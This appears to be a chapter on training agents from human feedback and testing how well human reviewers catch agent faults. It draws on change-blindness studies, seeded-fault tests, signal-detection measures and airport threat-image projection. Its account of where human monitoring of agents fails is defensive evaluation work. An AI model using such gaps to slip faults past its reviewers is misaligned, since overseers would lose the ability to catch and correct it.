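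In a simulation, the trainer can return to a point before the mistake. Burn, Crabbe and Hwa (2021), in *Let's Do the Time Warp Again*, let 49 people pause an agent learning the arcade game Frogger, rewind it by up to 50 time steps and take over from there. Each person had at most ten minutes, and the agents then continued learning alone. The assisted agents reached an average reward of 41, compared with 26 for agents without help and 42 to 45 for agents taught by programs that had already learned the game.

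Rewinding let trainers find the right moment, but they still had to play at a human pace. When they hesitated and pressed nothing, the agent recorded "do nothing" as their advice. Quick improvement was also a poor guide to how well someone had taught. Agents that scored above average right after their lessons ended up slightly worse than the others (39 against 42), possibly because they had explored less of the game.

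### Which method depends most on the trainer's speed

The table compares these methods for an agent that acts too fast for the trainer to respond to single actions.

| Method | Effect of a slow trainer | Main limit with a very fast agent |
|---|---|---|
| Live rating | Rewards and penalties reach the wrong actions | Hundreds or thousands of actions share each rating |
| Live correction | The agent learns to recover from mistakes instead of avoiding them | The trainer can't demonstrate actions faster than human speed |
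| Correction after rewinding | The trainer can still find the right moment, but hesitates while playing | Same as for live correction, and it needs a simulator that can go back |
| Clip comparison | Labeling takes longer, but the labels stay attached to the right clips | The trainer can't see brief events or slow consequences |

Clip comparison depends least on the trainer's speed, so it is the best choice when a clip shows how good the behavior is. Corrections are more useful when the agent needs to learn an action it would rarely discover by itself, provided a person can perform that action. *CueLearner* (2025) proposes a method between the two, in which the trainer picks from a few options for how the agent should change its action. The trainer doesn't have to know the best action, but a late answer can still apply to the wrong action.

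### Slowing the task down

If an agent is learning in a simulator, engineers can slow the whole task down so that live ratings arrive in time. Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016), in *A Need for Speed*, tested this with 60 people who trained a virtual dog to follow commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room". One dog took a step every 0.5 seconds and another every 2 seconds. A third slowed down when it was unsure what to do. Its uncertainty, H, was 0 if it was certain of the best action and 0.69 if two actions seemed equally likely. The time per step, in seconds, was

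T = 0.5 + 1.5 / (1 + e^(−10(H − 0.5)))

so the dog took a step about every 0.5 seconds when it was certain and every 1.8 seconds when it was torn between two actions.

The dog with variable speed learned in significantly less time than the slow dog, and in a similar number of steps. It needed significantly fewer steps than the fast dog and took about the same amount of time. Trainers were also more likely to give it feedback when it moved slowly, which is when it needed the most help. One trainer said, "I feel less stressful when the dog slows down". But 73% of the trainers who had a preference favored a dog with a constant speed, mostly because it was easier to predict or control.

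Slowing the task shortens only the part of the delay that comes from the trainer. If the agent takes r steps a second at full speed, a consequence takes c seconds of game time to appear, the trainer needs h seconds to respond to it, and the slowdown factor is k, then the number of steps between the action and the feedback is

n = r × (c + h/k)

For the car that hits a wall, r is 15, c is 0 and h is 0.4, so slowing it tenfold reduces the gap from 6 steps to 0.6. In Bowling, where r is 20 and the pins might take 2 seconds to fall, a trainer who needs half a second to respond is 50 steps late at full speed and still 41 steps late at a tenth of the speed. At that slower speed, a 15-minute lesson would also cover only 90 seconds of normal play.

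Whether the learned behavior carries over to full speed depends on how the engineers slow the task. If the simulator waits longer between steps, the behavior carries over, provided the agent can choose its actions quickly enough at full speed. The virtual dog's house works this way, because nothing moves while the dog waits. Peng and colleagues did not test a task in which things keep moving while the agent waits.

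Making the agent act less often is riskier, and Knox and Stone warn that it may change the character of the task. An agent that balances a pole with 15 corrections a second can keep each one small, but if it makes only one a second, the pole may fall before the next correction. Similarly, a real robot arm that learns to carry a full cup at quarter speed would still need practice at full speed.

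## Testing whether the reviewers are right

An agent that learns from people's judgments also learns from their mistakes, and those mistakes can let a bad agent pass review. An organization therefore needs to know how often its reviewers are right, and it can't find out by asking them.

### How well people think they watch

People often miss a large change in a scene if something briefly interrupts their view. Psychologists call this change blindness, and most people don't expect it to happen to them. Beck, Levin and Angelone (2007), in *Change blindness blindness*, had 102 students search a picture for a pair of glasses. The screen then went blank for a fifth of a second, and when the picture returned, one object had replaced another. Only 38% of the students noticed. The experimenters pointed out such changes to a second group of 24, and 20 of them thought they would have noticed most of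 the changes unprompted.

People who knew a change was coming judged their own ability much more accurately. They expected to notice 71% of the changes, and a similar group noticed 78%. People were overconfident about changes nobody had told them to look for, and many of an agent's faults are of that kind.

*Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* (Smallman and St. John) found similar overconfidence in people watching a simulated naval display. Without any aid, they correctly identified only 34% of critical aircraft changes, and their confidence dropped by 26% after they tried the task. *Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) adds that participants had underestimated how useful automatic change detection would be. Reviewers who choose their own tools may therefore choose badly, like the people who kept using a replay button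 that didn't help them.

People's confidence is also a poor guide to whether they understand an agent. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained Ms. Pac-Man agents to pursue one of four goals, such as eating dots or losing a life quickly. They gave 100 people four kinds of explanation and asked which goal each agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

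| Explanation | Correct answers | Correct when "very confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53% | 60% |
| Description and chart of the rewards it expected | 35% | 35% |
| Sentence describing its next action | 29% | 21% |
| Image highlighting what influenced its next action | 23% | 24% |

Confidence was a useful sign of accuracy only for the video, which was also the only explanation that helped much. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 200 people who learned to predict a simulated classifier. Their ratings of their own understanding matched their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, so people given flawed explanations, who most needed a warning, couldn't rely on those ratings.

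### A test with seeded faults

Suppose a firm wants to know how its reviewers should check an agent that acts 1,000 times a second. It prepares 100 clips with one planted fault each and 100 with none. The faults include reactions to outdated prices and slow drifts toward a limit, and they last between 2 milliseconds and 20 seconds. The firm can then see which review method works for which faults.

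The test randomly assigns reviewers to four groups. The first sees each clip once at full speed, as a live watcher would. The second can pause and repeat the clip at normal speed, the third uses slow motion, and the fourth reads a change log. All four get the same total time, since slow motion might otherwise seem better only because people spent longer on it. Some of the faults in the clips should be of types the log wasn't built to list, or the log will give its readers the answers.

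The firm should create the faults by altering the agent and running it again, rather than editing a recording. If it edits one order in a market recording, the other traders' orders stay the same, and a reviewer may spot the mismatch instead of the fault.

Getting the difficulty right takes trial and error. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) describes attempts to build a flawed agent for the game Space Invaders. An agent that couldn't see half the screen played only in the other half, which anyone could notice. Hiding the barriers made no difference, because the agent learned where they were. The researchers finally hid the agent's own ship from it, and after long training it scored almost as well as a normal agent.

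Thirty people watched a video of each agent, and 57% picked the flawed one, but none could name the flaw. After they saw computer-generated game images showing what would have made each agent act differently, 90% picked the flawed agent and 60% named the flaw. Reviewers in the firm's test should therefore also say what is wrong and when it happens, since a correct verdict can be a lucky guess. A second group saw real game images chosen for a similar purpose, and their success rate fell from 63% to 47%. That fall could be due to chance, but it is a reason to test an aid before giving it to reviewers.

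### Better judgment or more suspicion

The hit rate h is the share of faulty clips that reviewers flag, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of clean clips that they flag. The hit rate alone is misleading, because someone who flags every clip will find every fault. As with the alert detector, the reviewers' sensitivity is d′ = z(h) − z(f). Their criterion is

c = −(z(h) + z(f)) / 2

The value of c is positive when reviewers are reluctant to flag clips and negative when they flag them readily. The table shows invented results for the four groups.

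| Method | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live view | 10% | 7% | 0.19 | 1.38 |
| Replay at normal speed | 50% | 7% | 1.48 | 0.74 |
| Slow replay | 77% | 23% | 1.48 | 0.00 |
| Change log | 77% | 7% | 2.21 | 0.37 |

At normal speed, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.07) is −1.48, so d′ is 1.48. In slow motion the two values are 0.74 and −0.74, which gives the same d′. Slow motion made these reviewers more willing to report a fault, as it did in one of the referee studies, but no better at recognizing faults. The firm could have gotten the same result at normal speed by telling reviewers to flag anything doubtful. The change log did improve their judgment.

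Even the share of correct verdicts would hide the rise in false alarms. That share increases from 71.5% at normal speed to 77% in slow motion because half of the test clips are faulty. In real work, perhaps 100 clips in 10,000 are faulty. Reviewers watching in slow motion would then find 27 more faults but raise 1,584 more false alarms, about 59 for each extra fault found.

The results also need a margin of error. With 100 judgments of faulty clips and 100 of clean clips per method, each d′ has a margin of about ±0.4 to 0.5, so the firm needs more judgments to detect a small difference. If a group finds every fault or raises no false alarms, z is infinite. The usual fix is to add a half to the number of flagged clips and one to the total before calculating each rate.

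### Fictional threats in airport baggage

Reviewers who know that half the clips are faulty will search harder than they do in ordinary work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did. People become more reluctant to report targets when they are rare, as in the experiment with rows of disks. They also look at fewer objects in each image, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. A more realistic test therefore hides a few faults among ordinary work.

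Many airports already do this. Their software adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags. If the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image, since the bag could also contain a real threat.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed about 1.2 million of these fictional threats, which 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. The system put them in 2.9% of bags. The researchers first asked how many threats a screener must see before the score says much about that person. They measured this by reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners and not from luck. About 100 threats gave a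 reliability of 0.7, provided the average hit rate was below 90%. If a score has reliability r₁, a test k times as long has a reliability of

r₂ = kr₁ / (1 + (k − 1)r₁)

Thirty threats would therefore give a reliability of only about 0.41, and 400 would give about 0.90. A reliability of 0.7 is good enough for comparing groups, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual.

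If an agent's reviewer spends two minutes on each clip and 3% of the clips contain seeded faults, the reviewer sees about one seeded fault an hour and needs almost 14 working days to see 100.

The researchers then compared the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the same screeners. Screeners who found more fictional threats also did better in the covert tests. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of detecting the item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. But the average hit rate in the covert tests was 79%, lower than for the fictional threats. Some projected images look artificial, and screeners may recognize ones they have seen before. An organization should therefore replace its seeded faults regularly and treat the hit rate on them as optimistic.

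Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate d′, because the airport's count of rejected bags included many that broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. An organization that wants to measure false alarms has to include clips it knows are clean.

Seeded faults may also improve detection, though the evidence is mixed. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that screeners found more threats when threats were common, and that the improvement lasted when they became rare again. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets, including slowing their responses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known test cases did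 not improve sensitivity over double screening.

### When reviewers agree

If two reviewers judge the same clips separately, their disagreements show that at least one of them is wrong. But simple agreement looks impressive whenever faults are rare. Suppose each of two reviewers flags 50 clips out of 1,000, and only 10 of those are the same. They still agree on 920 clips, or 92%. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, is

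κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If each reviewer flagged 5% of clips at random, they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A high kappa doesn't prove that the reviewers are right, because they may all make the same mistake. If a 2-millisecond fault falls between two video frames, everyone who watches the video will agree that nothing happened. People can also share a wrong assumption. When Towers and colleagues showed people images highlighting what had influenced an agent, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals, so a vote would have been wrong each time. Many people mistook the agent that was trying to lose a life for one that was eating dots.

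Shared mistakes also reduce the value of a second reviewer. If two people each miss 40% of faults and their misses are independent, only 16% of faults will be missed by both. If they always miss the same faults, the second reviewer catches nothing new. It helps to give them different material, such as a replay for one and a log for the other, and to keep them from discussing a clip before both have judged it.

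### Predicting what the agent will do next

Predicting an agent's behavior can also show how well reviewers understand it. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) had 124 people predict which of four objects an agent would attack at each of 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. Participants saw the agent's choice after each prediction. Their success varied greatly from one decision to the next and showed no sign of improving over time. A score from two or three situations would therefore be a poor measure of a reviewer's understanding.

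Reviewers can score well at predicting a fast agent's next action without understanding the agent. If a controller repeats its last action 99% of the time, a reviewer who always predicts a repeat will be right 99% of the time. The test should stop the recording just before possible changes in behavior, ask about the next episode rather than the next action, and compare the reviewer's score with that of a simple rule, such as always predicting a repeat.

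A correct prediction can come from a wrong explanation. Baer and colleagues found that some people predicted the classifier accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it used. In the oil trade, a reviewer might correctly predict that the agent will cancel the large sell orders but think it does so because the price changed. The tester can check this by asking for a prediction at a moment when the price has changed but the small order hasn't traded. Prediction also tests only whether reviewers understand the agent, since someone could predict all of those cancellations and see nothing wrong with them.

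### Faults nobody thought of

Seeded faults can test only for problems someone has imagined, and skill at finding those may not carry over to others. Innovations Report's *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates* describes an experiment in which 16 volunteers practiced finding knives in X-ray images. They improved, but not when the knives were a different size.

The agent in the strategy game had a fault that nobody had planted. It expected penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. Only 8 of the 124 participants mentioned this, and all 8 had seen charts of the rewards the agent expected. Anderson and colleagues had asked participants to describe how the agent worked, not to list its faults, but reviewers also don't know which unforeseen fault to look for.

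An organization can get some idea of what its reviewers miss from outcomes that don't depend on their judgment, such as customer complaints, unexplained losses or worn parts. The covert airport tests are only partly a model for this, because they checked the projected images against real objects but used the same categories of threat as the images.

Suppose a firm's reviewers catch 77% of seeded faults. Over the next six months, complaints reveal 20 real faults in episodes the reviewers had already checked. They had flagged only 5 of these, a hit rate of 25%. If they had found nothing wrong in 300 random episodes, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the fault rate at 1.3% with a 77% hit rate, but at 4% with a 25% hit rate.

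The second figure is rough because it is based on only 20 cases, and faults that lead to complaints may be easier or harder to see than others. Some faults also have no visible outcome for a long time. The Space Invaders agent that couldn't see its own ship scored almost as well as the normal one, so the fault didn't show in its score.
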